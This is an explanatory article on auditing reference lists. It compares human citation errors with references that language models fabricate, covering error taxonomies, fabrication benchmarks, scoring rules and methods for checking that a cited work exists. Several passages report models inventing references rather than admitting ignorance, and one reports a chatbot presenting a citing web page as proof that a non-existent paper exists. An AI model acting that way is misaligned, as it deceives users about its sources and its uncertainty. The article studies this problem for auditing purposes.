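# Auditing machine-fabricated references with the methods of human citation error research

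## How people and language models produce reference lists

A reference list identifies the publications a scholarly work relies on, so that readers can find them and check what the author took from them. People have always made mistakes in these lists, and specialists in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications and citations, have counted the mistakes for decades and followed some of them from paper to paper. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce many errors of a different kind, references to works that do not exist. Anyone who audits a reference list now has to deal with both kinds, and whether the existing methods work on fabricated references depends largely on how each kind of error comes about.

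### A correct reference and its faulty versions

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, describe a 1985 paper by de Lacey, Record and Wade as probably the first study of whether medical articles report their sources correctly. A reference to that paper has six fields: the authors and title, which identify the work, and the journal, year, volume and pages, which locate it. The altered versions in the table are made up for illustration.

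| Field | Correct reference | Reference error | Chimeric reference | Wholly invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | G. de Lacey, C. Record, J. Wade | unchanged | G. de Lacey, H. Jergas | P. Harmon, S. Whitlock |
| Title | How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals? | unchanged | How accurate are quotations in medical journal articles? | Reference drift in clinical periodicals |
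| Journal | British Medical Journal | unchanged | PeerJ | Annals of Clinical Bibliography |
| Year | 1985 | 1958 | 2015 | 1991 |
| Volume | 291 | unchanged | 3 | 12 |
| Pages | 884–886 | unchanged | 884–886 | 44–59 |

A *reference error* is a wrong detail (author, title, year, volume, page or identifier) in a reference to a work that exists. If 1985 becomes 1958, for example, a reader who searches for the title will still find the paper. Some differences are legitimate short forms rather than errors. *Data in abstracts of research articles* (Siebers, 2002) cites the same paper with "BMJ (Clin Res Ed)" as the journal and "884-6" as the pages.

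A *quotation error* is a citation of a real work that does not support the statement beside it. The table has no column for these errors because every field in the reference can be correct. De Lacey and colleagues found quotation errors in 15% of 300 references and considered 6.3% of all references seriously misleading. Citing their study as evidence that half of all medical references misrepresent their sources, for example, would be a quotation error. Researchers usually grade an error as major if the source does not support the statement at all, and as minor if the statement gets something wrong but the claim still holds. Some studies also count indirect references as minor errors, such as citing a review article when the evidence comes from an original study.

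The chimeric and wholly invented versions are both *non-existent references*, which refer to works that nobody ever published. A *chimeric reference* combines details of real works, here de Lacey's name and page numbers with Jergas's name, journal and year. A non-existent reference is a *machine-fabricated reference* if a language model produced it, but non-existence alone does not show that one did. In *GHOSTCITE*, an audit of 2.2 million citations in computer science papers, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a 2022 security paper that cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper. They searched the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. ChatGPT also appeared in 2022, but nobody knows how the reference got into the citing paper.

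An *unmatched reference* is one for which an automated search found no record, though it may still be real. Xu and colleagues searched Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" and found nothing. A manual search then found a paper by the same two authors at the same venue under a much longer title, which showed that the apparent invention was a reference error.

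A badly damaged reference can be hard to distinguish from a reference to a work that doesn't exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models and judged 13 references to be fabricated, nine of them chimeric. One of the nine, for a real method called Self-Refine, has the correct identifier for the real paper but an invented author list and extra words in the title. İlter treats a reference as an error if it points to an identifiable work but changes the title or an author's name, and as fabricated if no publication matches its title and authors. The Self-Refine reference is classed as fabricated under this rule, though it could fairly be called a mangled reference to a real work. An auditor with a more lenient rule would count fewer fabrications in the same lists.

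Much of the literature calls all of this "hallucination". LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* records an early use of the word in a 2015 blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, about a language model that had written an incorrect citation link. Researchers apply the term so differently that their counts are hard to compare. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, counts a missing author as a hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, excludes omissions if the remaining details are correct and the work is identifiable. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 58.3% of the citations labelled as hallucinated are categorised as "probable real", meaning that their titles narrowly missed the threshold for a match. The mix of types also varies. İlter found nine chimeras among 13 references, while Ansari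 (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of 100 machine-made citations from one conference as total fabrications.

### How people build reference lists

Ideally, an author reads a work and takes its details from the work itself. Any mistakes then come from typing or memory. The author may swap two digits or drop a co-author. An author may also mix up the details of two similar papers, producing a chimeric reference without using a machine.

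Many authors copy references from other papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, argued that when the same misprint recurs in different papers, the later authors copied the reference without reading the work. They conceded that an author might copy a reference and still read the paper, but thought this unlikely before the internet, when copying a reference took almost as much effort as typing one from the original. Their later *Theory of citing* (2011) cites Broadus's earlier finding that 34 citing papers, 23% of those examined, repeated a faulty reference from a well-known book. It also includes evidence that quotation errors spread by copying. Hoerman and Nowicke looked at seven papers that reproduced a passage from the philosopher Ortega and also cited an earlier work quoting it, and six of them repeated every distortion in that earlier quotation.

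Software has since changed how authors compile references. A reference manager stores bibliographic records and formats them into a list, and most authors fill it by importing records, often in a plain-text format called BibTeX. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 72.6% of whom said they mainly use the "Cite" button in Google Scholar. Another 17.9% export records from publishers, and only 4.8% copy entries from other papers. 41.5% admitted to pasting BibTeX entries without checking them. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share is probably higher.

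Importing references prevents most typing mistakes, but any error in the stored record reaches everyone who imports it. Sixteen conference papers in the audit cite AugMix, a paper on image classification, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the likely source to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, where the cite button returned that title. Sixteen authors could have made this mistake independently, each with the correct paper open on the screen. Identical errors used to be good evidence that one author had copied from another, but a shared faulty record weakens that inference.

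### How a language model writes a reference

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it retains of that text in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Without a search tool, it cannot look up a reference, so it generates one piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The result nearly always looks right because references follow rigid templates.

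*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) describes a reference that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fabricated when asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. The model gave the title "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and a page range, but no such paper exists. The opening of the title belongs to a real paper, some of the author names to another, and the journal to a third source. The rest of the title and the volume and page numbers are fictitious.

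Niimi then had the same model generate 100 references across twenty computer science topics and compared them with the real records. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a stand-in for how often the paper's details appear in training text. At around 90 citations the model began to shift from composing records to recalling them, and beyond roughly 1,200 it reproduced them almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than other fields, since people mention them in ordinary prose. Accuracy for co-authors and journal names, which rarely occur outside reference lists, stayed near zero until a paper had about a thousand citations, and volumes and pages were unreliable even then. Accuracy for the year showed no relation to citation count; Niimi suspects that the model guesses the year from when the topic was active. The model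 still made errors on heavily cited papers, merging some on generative adversarial networks into a single record whose title, which included "A Review and New Perspectives", belonged to neither of the lead author's papers. The field-by-field results rest on 68 partly wrong records from one model in one discipline, so the thresholds are rough.

None of this explains why a model does not simply leave a gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Part of their explanation is statistical. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that for a model after its initial training

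$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, misclassifies an even mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that sound plausible. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after initial training. Page numbers fit the formula well because each article has one correct range and hundreds of plausible wrong ones, with no pattern that reveals the right one. A model that cannot tell the correct range from the others will print wrong ones.

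In a special case of the result, a model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that references to publications tend to appear more than once, so this bound gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Niimi's model still made errors on papers with dozens of citations, so rarity in the training text cannot be the only cause.

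Incentives also encourage models to guess. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, and developers who tune for those scores end up with models that guess. The form of a request can also encourage guessing. Niimi's prompt allowed empty fields but required five complete entries and barred explanation, which left the model little room to decline.

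### Why retrieval still leaves wrong fields

A program that retrieves a reference, rather than composing one, sends an identifier or a query to a database and gets back a stored record. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) describes how academic search tools can use retrieval. The database attaches a code to each passage it supplies, the model writes only that code after a sentence, and ordinary software checks that the code exists and replaces it with the full reference. The model never writes an author's name or a page number, so it cannot invent one, but it can still attach a genuine reference to a claim that the work does not support.

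Chatbots with general web search often find pages about a paper and then write the reference themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the BibTeX entries. The models ran a search for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct, because that required all nine fields to be right. Field accuracy fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, with the largest drop, 51.8 percentage points, in page numbers.

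That pattern resembles the one Niimi found without search, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they could copy. The vendors' interfaces do not show whether a given field was remembered or copied. Most of the faulty entries (65.2%) had only one or two wrong fields, and the model substituted all the details of a different paper in only 14 of 1,372. Multiple versions of a paper add to the confusion, because a preprint (a version posted before formal publication) and the later journal article can have different years, venues and identifiers. A reference that mixes these details does not accurately describe either version.

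Every request in that experiment named a real paper, so it measured reference errors far more than invention. Models still produce non-existent references when they choose the works themselves. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* counted 195 among the 2,736 references that ChatGPT supplied on orthopaedic guidelines. Search can even make a non-existent reference seem real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that does not exist, it presented a web page that only cited the paper as evidence that the paper existed.

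### Identifiers and indexes

Many references end with a DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication. The DOI of Henry Small's 1973 paper on co-citation is 10.1002/asi.4630240406. The digits before the slash are a prefix that belongs to the registrant, usually the publisher, who chooses the rest. Anyone can enter the code into the DOI system and reach the work's current page. A DOI that leads nowhere or to another work is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the reference was invented, since a reference to a real paper can contain a mistyped DOI. The look of a DOI does not show whether a reference is real, because several of İlter's chimeric references had DOIs of the right form, with the right prefix for the journal or conference they named.

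Behind the codes stand the indexes that auditors search:

- Crossref registers DOIs for scholarly publishers and keeps the bibliographic details that publishers deposit with them.
- PubMed covers biomedicine and gives each record its own number, the PMID.
- OpenAlex is an open index of works, authors and venues across all fields, including material without a Crossref DOI.
- Semantic Scholar is another broad index, and many AI research tools draw on it.
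- Google Scholar reaches further than the others into preprints, conference papers and technical reports.

None of them is complete. They often lack books, theses, reports and older print-only works, so an unmatched reference may be real.

Tay explains that a citation index collects a set of works, extracts the references from each and tries to match every reference to a record it already holds. Misspelt names and abbreviated journal titles make the matching difficult. If the matching rules are too loose, the index can count a non-existent reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

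The indexes differ in how they handle a reference that matches no record. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that they can link to a record. Google Scholar often creates a new entry, labelled CITATION, from whatever details the citing papers gave, so the entry is evidence only that somebody cited the work. It usually has no link to a full text and never has an abstract, but it has a citation count and looks much like any other search result. Many of these entries describe real works, including Tay's own blog posts, but others do not. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on detecting hardware tampering that exists only as CITATION entries, with a volume and page number that do not fit the journal. They suspect that some such references began as citations to internal or restricted documents.

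### The auditor's questions

An auditor checking a doubtful reference must first establish whether the work exists. Neither an empty search result nor an entry built from other people's reference lists settles this. If the work does not exist, or exists with different details, the auditor then looks for the source of the error. It may be the author, a language model or a faulty cite button, among others, and these can leave similar traces. Finally, the auditor checks whether the error has spread. A mistake confined to one list needs correcting there, but one that other authors have picked up needs tracing through the papers that repeat it.

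If a cited work exists, someone still has to compare it with the sentence that cites it to determine whether it supports the claim, because a bibliographic record can't show this. This check also catches problems that every earlier check misses. For example, a *post-retraction citation* is one made after the journal withdrew the paper. The paper still exists and the reference may be flawless, so finding the problem requires checking whether the paper's findings still stand.

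## How often people and language models get references wrong

If an auditor finds misspelt names and wrong page numbers in three of a list's forty references, the list has a lower error rate than the average list printed in medical journals before language models existed. Older audits of those journals are a poor guide to how unusual it is for three of the works not to exist, because the audits had no category for invented references.

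### Reference errors before language models

Most of the evidence on human error comes from medicine. The broadest summary is *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, a Cochrane systematic review by Wager and Middleton. They searched the literature up to June 2007 and found 66 surveys of reference accuracy. In the median survey, 38% of references contained an error. The median for quotation errors was 20%. A median gives small and large surveys equal weight, so 38% may not be the share of all medical references that are wrong.

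Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, tried to compare all 114 references in one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery with the original articles or online records. Mohta was able to check 106 of them, and 29 of those (27%) had at least one error. The 29 references contained 44 errors, 34 of which were a wrong first author, a wrong co-author or the wrong number of names. Mohta classed 13 of the 44 errors as major, meaning that the first author, journal, year, volume or first page was wrong. Of the 31 minor errors, 22 were wrong co-author names.

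Larger samples also contain errors, at different rates. In *How accurate are the references in Emergency Medical Journal?*, Raja and Cooper checked all 2,561 references the journal printed in 2003 and found errors in 19% and major errors in 8%. In *Author, verify your references!*, Putterman and Lossos found errors in a third of a random sample of references from a year of two Israeli medical journals. About 76% of the errors were in the authors or the title, and 8% of the references had errors so severe that they could not identify the cited article.

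Both of these audits report major errors in 8% of references, but they define a major error differently. Raja and Cooper counted an error as major if it severely reduced the quality of the reference. Putterman and Lossos counted one as major only if the reference no longer led to an article. Under Mohta's rule, a wrong year is a major error even when the title is perfect. That made sense when a reader had to find the right volume on a shelf. A reader who pastes the title into a search engine will hardly notice a wrong year, but a garbled title will cause more trouble than it used to. Auditors should therefore check the definition before borrowing a "major error" rate from an old survey.

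We can learn little from these audits about how often people cited works that did not exist. The 8% from the Israeli journals is at best an upper limit for two journals, because a reference to a real article can be too damaged to identify. Mohta could not check eight references, but most were to textbooks and other non-journal publications, and there is no reason to think any were invented. When Jergas and Baethge later combined studies of quotation errors, they excluded references too faulty to trace. That was sensible for their purpose, since no one can compare a claim with a source they cannot find, but it left out the references most like today's fabrications.

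These surveys all looked at references in print, after editors had had a chance to correct them. Wager and Middleton found that more intensive editing was associated with fewer reference errors, and in two studies so were instructions to authors. Submitted manuscripts therefore probably had more reference errors than the printed versions. This matters when comparing people with language models, because most tests of models measure unedited output.

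The surveys are also old. Much of the recent work has been on quotation errors instead. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) asked 2,648 authors to judge a citation of their own article and found an error rate of 16.6%. They found no significant difference between disciplines and suspect that differences in method caused the wide variation in earlier quotation studies. The same may well be true of reference errors, where the rules for counting vary just as much.

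Few authors now type references by hand, so the old rates may not describe present-day human lists either. But software also makes mistakes. In *MEDLINE citation tool accuracy*, Scheinfeld and Chung (2024) tested the automatic cite buttons in two medical databases, PubMed and Ovid MEDLINE, taking 30 references from each. None of the 60 references, all produced without a language model, was completely correct, and Ovid did worse than PubMed. A standard of complete correctness presumably catches faults of style as well as wrong facts, which would help explain why every reference failed even though the databases hold the right details.

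### Early tests of chatbots

Researchers began asking chatbots for references soon after ChatGPT appeared. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* traces this work back to Walters and Wilder (2023), who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that did not exist. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval tested GPT-3.5 on economics and found that over 30% of its references were to nonexistent works, and that it was less reliable on more specialised topics. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are of historical interest only, but researchers still use the method of asking a model for a piece of academic writing and then trying to find every work in its reference list.

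Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature, that Linardon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders, with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of those to real publications contained errors, often a DOI that was wrong or led nowhere.

The 45% applies only to the references that existed. If a fifth of all the references were fabricated and 45% of the rest were faulty, then about 36% of the whole list was real but contained errors, and only about 44% was entirely correct. A report that gives only the fabrication rate therefore leaves out most of the faulty references.

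Among real references, GPT-4o's error rate was not far above the 38% in Wager and Middleton's median survey, but the comparison is too loose to show that the model gets real works wrong about as often as people do and that invention is the only new fault. Many of the model's errors were in DOIs, which barely existed at the time of most of the old surveys and which Mohta's list of errors does not include. A reference with the right author, title, journal and pages but a bad DOI would fail Linardon's check and pass Mohta's. The model also produced its references as a draft, whereas the surveys examined finished articles.

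The fabrication rate depended heavily on the disorder. *How LLMs Cite* reports a rate of 6% for major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This fits Niimi's finding that models reproduce the details of heavily cited papers far better than those of obscure ones. It also makes the overall rate less informative, because the test covered only three disorders and replacing a familiar one with an obscure one could have moved the rate by several percentage points.

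### Two large benchmarks

In the two largest tests, researchers check references with software instead of by hand. This lets them check far more references, but it means they count unmatched references and treat them as fabricated.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. In each prompt they asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed machine-readable format, with no explanations or apologies. Their program then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and classed the reference as invalid if it found no title that was at least 90% similar. The program ignored the other fields, so a reference with the right title but the wrong year passed, and a reference to a real paper failed if its title was badly garbled.

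A complete set of answers would have contained 375,440 references. The models often broke the required format, so Xu and colleagues could extract only 331,809, and 50.29% of those were invalid. When they checked samples of the program's labels by hand, all 400 references labelled "valid" were real, and 392 of the 400 labelled "invalid" were labelled correctly. The eight mistakes were mostly websites and other non-papers, or works that the databases covered badly. On this evidence, the benchmark is quite accurate at measuring how often titles can't be found.

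The rates for individual models ran from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max were between 21% and 24%. GPT-5 was at 50.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.5% and Grok 4 Fast at 80.0%. Four of the five models with the highest rates were small, so the top of the range poorly represents the chatbots that most researchers use. Two of these small models returned so much unusable output that their rates are based on far fewer references than the other models' rates.

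Topic made nearly as much difference as the choice of model. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate was 28.8% for research on computation and language and 80.2% for research on digital libraries. DeepSeek, the best model overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Grok got every reference wrong in artificial intelligence, even though the field has an enormous literature. Xu and colleagues found that Grok had pieced most of these references together from the example papers in the prompt, so different examples might have produced a very different rate.

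The share of invalid references also varied with the date the models gave, from 27.6% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a model without search cannot recall a paper published after its training data ended. It can decline to name one, but the prompt insisted on the full number of references. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens when people write papers.

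*How LLMs Cite* covers 10 models and about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Its gentler instructions asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. Software compared the resulting 69,557 references with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and classed 41.7% as hallucinated, with rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate again varied by field, at 26.6% in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering.

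### What the matching rule does to the rate

The headline rates in *How LLMs Cite* depend on a scoring rule that gives each reference up to 100 points. A reference gets up to 60 points for how closely its title matches the most similar title in the databases, up to 20 for its authors and up to 20 for its year. It needs 80 points to count as real.

If a model cites a real paper with ten different words in its title and gets one of those words wrong, the title earns 49 of the 60 points, because the rule divides the number of words the two titles share by the number of different words in both together, here 9/11. Correct authors and a correct year bring the total to 89, and the reference counts as real. If the year is also wrong and earns nothing, the total is 69, and the reference counts as hallucinated, even though under the terms used here it has two reference errors and a reader would find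 the paper in seconds.

Lowering the pass mark to 65 has a large effect:

| Model | Hallucinated if the pass mark is 80 | Hallucinated if the pass mark is 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
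| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All references | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The models' answers are identical in both columns. More than half of the "hallucinations" disappear because the software now accepts a looser match.

The lower figures are probably nearer to the true share of non-existent references. In a second check, a model with web search classified 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 as genuine, along with 8 of 75 previously labelled hallucinated. These samples are small, and using one language model to check others is not ideal. Still, if about 95% of the references in the middle group exist, the 41.7% consists largely of damaged references to real works.

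The choice of pass mark also affects which model looks better. GPT-5-nano appears far more reliable than the older GPT-4o-mini at a pass mark of 80 but slightly less reliable at 65. Other comparisons hold at both pass marks. GPT-5-mini has the lowest rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does worse than its predecessor, so a newer model is not automatically a safer source of references. The larger Llama and GPT-5 models also do better than the smaller models in their families.

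The 69,557 references also include answers to prompts that gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to pick five. Copying from a list is much easier than recalling papers from memory, so if the models mostly kept to the list, their rates for unaided recall must have been higher than the table shows.

The experiment also included prompts that did not ask for references, but their instructions told the models not to cite specific papers or authors. None of the 3,030 answers contained any references. *How LLMs Cite* concludes that requests for citations induce the fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency to fabricate. The result shows that all ten models followed the instruction, but not what they would do if a user asked for an explanation without saying whether to include references, which is how a fabricated reference could reach someone who never requested one.

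Two models appear in both benchmarks, which allows a rough test of whether fabrication rates hold from one benchmark to another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 14.2% in Xu and colleagues' benchmark and 28.9% in *How LLMs Cite*, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 45.8% to 33.5%. If one benchmark were simply stricter, both rates would have changed in the same direction. The prompts, fields and matching rules all differed, and the published rates don't show which difference mattered most. An auditor can use either benchmark to compare models under one set of conditions, but can't treat its results as the models' general fabrication rates.

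### Does web search help?

Xu and colleagues ran every model with and without online search and found almost no benefit from search. The average rate of invalid references was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it. ERNIE's rate fell by nearly 8 percentage points, most models hardly changed, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. The set-up is a likelier explanation for GPT-5's result than web access itself, which is unlikely to make a capable model that much worse at finding real papers. The researchers reached all the models through a third-party platform and used its search setting, which they say may not match each vendor's full search tools. They also switched on step-by-step reasoning together with search, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of search.

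Rao and Callison-Burch used the vendors' own search tools, but set the easier task of writing records for named papers. GPT-5 returned a fully correct record for 46.1% of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 53.0% and Gemini 3 Flash for 53.6%. Even for famous papers, 32% to 40% of the records had at least one error, depending on the model. For papers from 2025 and 2026, 61% to 77% did.

These rates look high next to the human surveys, but one scoring rule raised them and another lowered them. A missing field counted as a fault, and 10.1% of all fields were missing, compared with 1.8% that were fabricated. Most of the faults were therefore blanks, which are a nuisance but do not mislead anyone. Rao and Callison-Burch also accepted the author field if the first author's surname was right. When they required every surname, accuracy in that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Co-author names were the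 largest category of error in Mohta's survey, so an auditor using Mohta's rules would have failed more of the models' records for errors in those names.

Chatbots with search got about half of their references fully right, while the medical databases whose cite buttons Scheinfeld and Chung tested got none right. This doesn't show that a chatbot is a better source of bibliographic details than PubMed, because the tests may have defined a correct reference differently. Rao and Callison-Burch ignored capital letters and accepted recognised variants of a journal's name, whereas a test of a cite button may reasonably demand the exact style.

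None of these experiments is a good measure of the most common case, in which a current chatbot uses its normal search tool and chooses works on a topic itself. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* comes closest, and found that 7.1% of the references on orthopaedic guidelines did not exist. The models in the two large benchmarks are mostly from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. Their rates are still useful evidence of how much the prompt, topic and counting rule matter, but they are out of date as forecasts of what a chatbot will do at the end of 2026.

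### Comparing like with like

Error rates are far higher in raw model output than in published work, because authors discard some references, editors catch others, and many authors never ask a model for references. Submitted manuscripts fall in between. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for a manual check. They also quote an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. In their own analysis of about 4,000 publications, they manually checked only the 100 most suspicious and confirmed at least one apparently non-existent reference in 65 of them.

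The rates differ in unit as well as stage, since some are shares of references and others are shares of papers with at least one bad reference. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, shows how the choice of unit affects the rate of quotation errors. Across 15 studies, there were 0.241 errors per reference. Papers often cite the same reference more than once, so the rate fell to 14.5% when Mogull divided the same errors by the number of citing passages.

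The table lists stage, unit and type of error in separate columns. Two rates are safely comparable only if they match in all three, and even then the definitions need checking.

| Source | Stage | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Published, before language models | Reference | Any wrong detail | 38% (median of 66 surveys) |
| Raja and Cooper | Published, before language models | Reference | Any wrong detail; major errors only | 19%; 8% |
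| Mohta | Published, before language models | Reference that could be checked | Any wrong detail | 27% |
| Putterman and Lossos | Published, before language models | Reference | Article impossible to identify | 8% |
| Walters and Wilder, as told in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Raw output | Reference | Non-existent work | 55% (GPT-3.5); 18% (GPT-4) |
| Linardon and colleagues, as told by Naddaf and Quill | Raw output | Reference | Non-existent work | Nearly 20% |
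| The same | Raw output | Reference to a real work | Any wrong detail | 45% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | Raw output | Reference | Non-existent work | 7.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Raw output | Reference | No sufficiently similar title found | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Raw output | Reference | Match score below 80; below 65 | 11.4% to 56.8%; 9.3% to 23.8% |
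| Rao and Callison-Burch | Raw output, with search | Record of a named real paper | Any of nine fields wrong or missing | 49.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill, on ICLR 2026 | Submission | Reference | Flagged by software, not yet confirmed | About 1.3% |
| Naddaf and Quill, on one politics journal | Submission | Paper | Rejected for fake references | 25% of about 100 |
| Naddaf and Quill, own analysis | Published, 2025 | Paper | At least one apparently non-existent work | At least 1.6% |
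| Xu and colleagues | Published, 2020–2025 | Paper | At least one invalid reference | 1.07% |
| The same | Published, 2020–2025 | Reference | Invalid | 0.034% |

Per reference, ordinary errors are about 1,100 times as common as invalid references. The first rate in the table, 38%, is a share of references, and Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid references among 2,199,409, which is 0.034%, or roughly one in 3,000. The 1.07% figure is the share of computer science papers with an invalid reference, so comparing it with the 38% gives a misleading ratio of about 35.

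Counting by paper gives a third answer. If each reference has the same chance *p* of being faulty, and one fault does not make another more likely, then the share of papers with at least one fault in *n* references is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The papers in the audit have 39 references on average. If *p* is 38%, almost every paper would contain an ordinary error, so such papers would be about 93 times as common as papers with an invalid reference. The same formula predicts that 1.3% of papers contain an invalid reference. The observed share is slightly lower, 1.07%, because some papers contain several.

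The same two sources therefore give a ratio of 35, 1,100 or 93. The ratio of 35 is a mistake because its units don't match. The other two use matching units, but they still compare medical journals from before 2007 with computer science papers from the 2020s, and 136 of the 739 invalid references were badly garbled references to real works. Neither ratio measures how reliable a chatbot is, because nobody knows how many of the 2.2 million references came from one.

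## Checking whether a cited work exists

In the papers that Xu and colleagues audited, one reference in 3,000 was invalid. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flags only 1% of real references will raise about 30 false alarms for every invalid reference it catches, so an existence check has to be very good at recognising real works. In the seven-step check, an auditor or a program extracts the reference from the document, splits it into fields, resolves its identifier, compares the title registered under that identifier with the cited title, searches several indexes, compares the authors, and passes any reference still in doubt to a person. One good record is enough to show that a work exists, so the check ends early for most references.

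### Extracting and parsing the reference

Most checkers start from a PDF, which stores the position of text on the page but usually not where one reference ends and the next begins. The checker has to find the reference list, cut it into entries and rejoin any entry split by a column or page break. It then has to work out which words are the title and which are names, journals or page numbers. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free tool that does this with a trained model, which gives each word in the entry one of 18 labels.

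If the parsing program drops the spaces from a title or adds an author's name to it, a search may return nothing, and a real reference will look fabricated. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, compared three ways of parsing references typeset in five styles. A parser with fixed rules got 85.6% of the author fields right, and adding a language model that reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. Title accuracy was highest, at 98.5%, when the model could also see an image of the entry. The remaining 1.5% of titles is about ten times the share of references in survey papers that İlter eventually judged to be fabricated.

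Li and colleagues also tested finished checkers on both kinds of input. Hallucinator, an open-source tool, wrongly flagged 31 of 1,023 real references (3%) when it read them from BibTeX files, but 99 of 579 (17%) when it read them from PDFs. The PDFs contained 1,015 real references, and the tool probably failed to extract the others, so the two samples are not quite the same. Li and colleagues' own checker, CiteTracer, read nearly all of them, and its false-positive rate still rose from 3.3% with BibTeX to 6.8% with PDFs. An auditor who can get a paper's source files should therefore use those for the references. If only a PDF is available, it is worth comparing a sample of the extracted entries with the printed list before searching.

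### Resolving the identifier

If a reference has a DOI, İlter's program first looks it up in the Handle System, the service behind all DOIs. Looking only in Crossref would miss many real DOIs. Crossref's 2015 blog post *DOIs and matching regular expressions* put its members' share of all registered DOIs at 65–75%.

The program then retrieves the title registered under the DOI and compares it with the cited title. Without this comparison, a reference with another work's DOI would pass. İlter found 41 references that cited real works but gave faulty identifiers. In 30 of them the identifier led to a different work, and only five had a DOI that did not resolve.

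A DOI may fail to resolve through no fault of the author. The digital library of the ACM, a computing society, displays some identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but nobody has registered them, so they never resolve. Preprints are also hard to check because authors rename them. The preprint server arXiv gives programs that query it only a paper's latest title, so İlter also compared each cited title with that of the first version.

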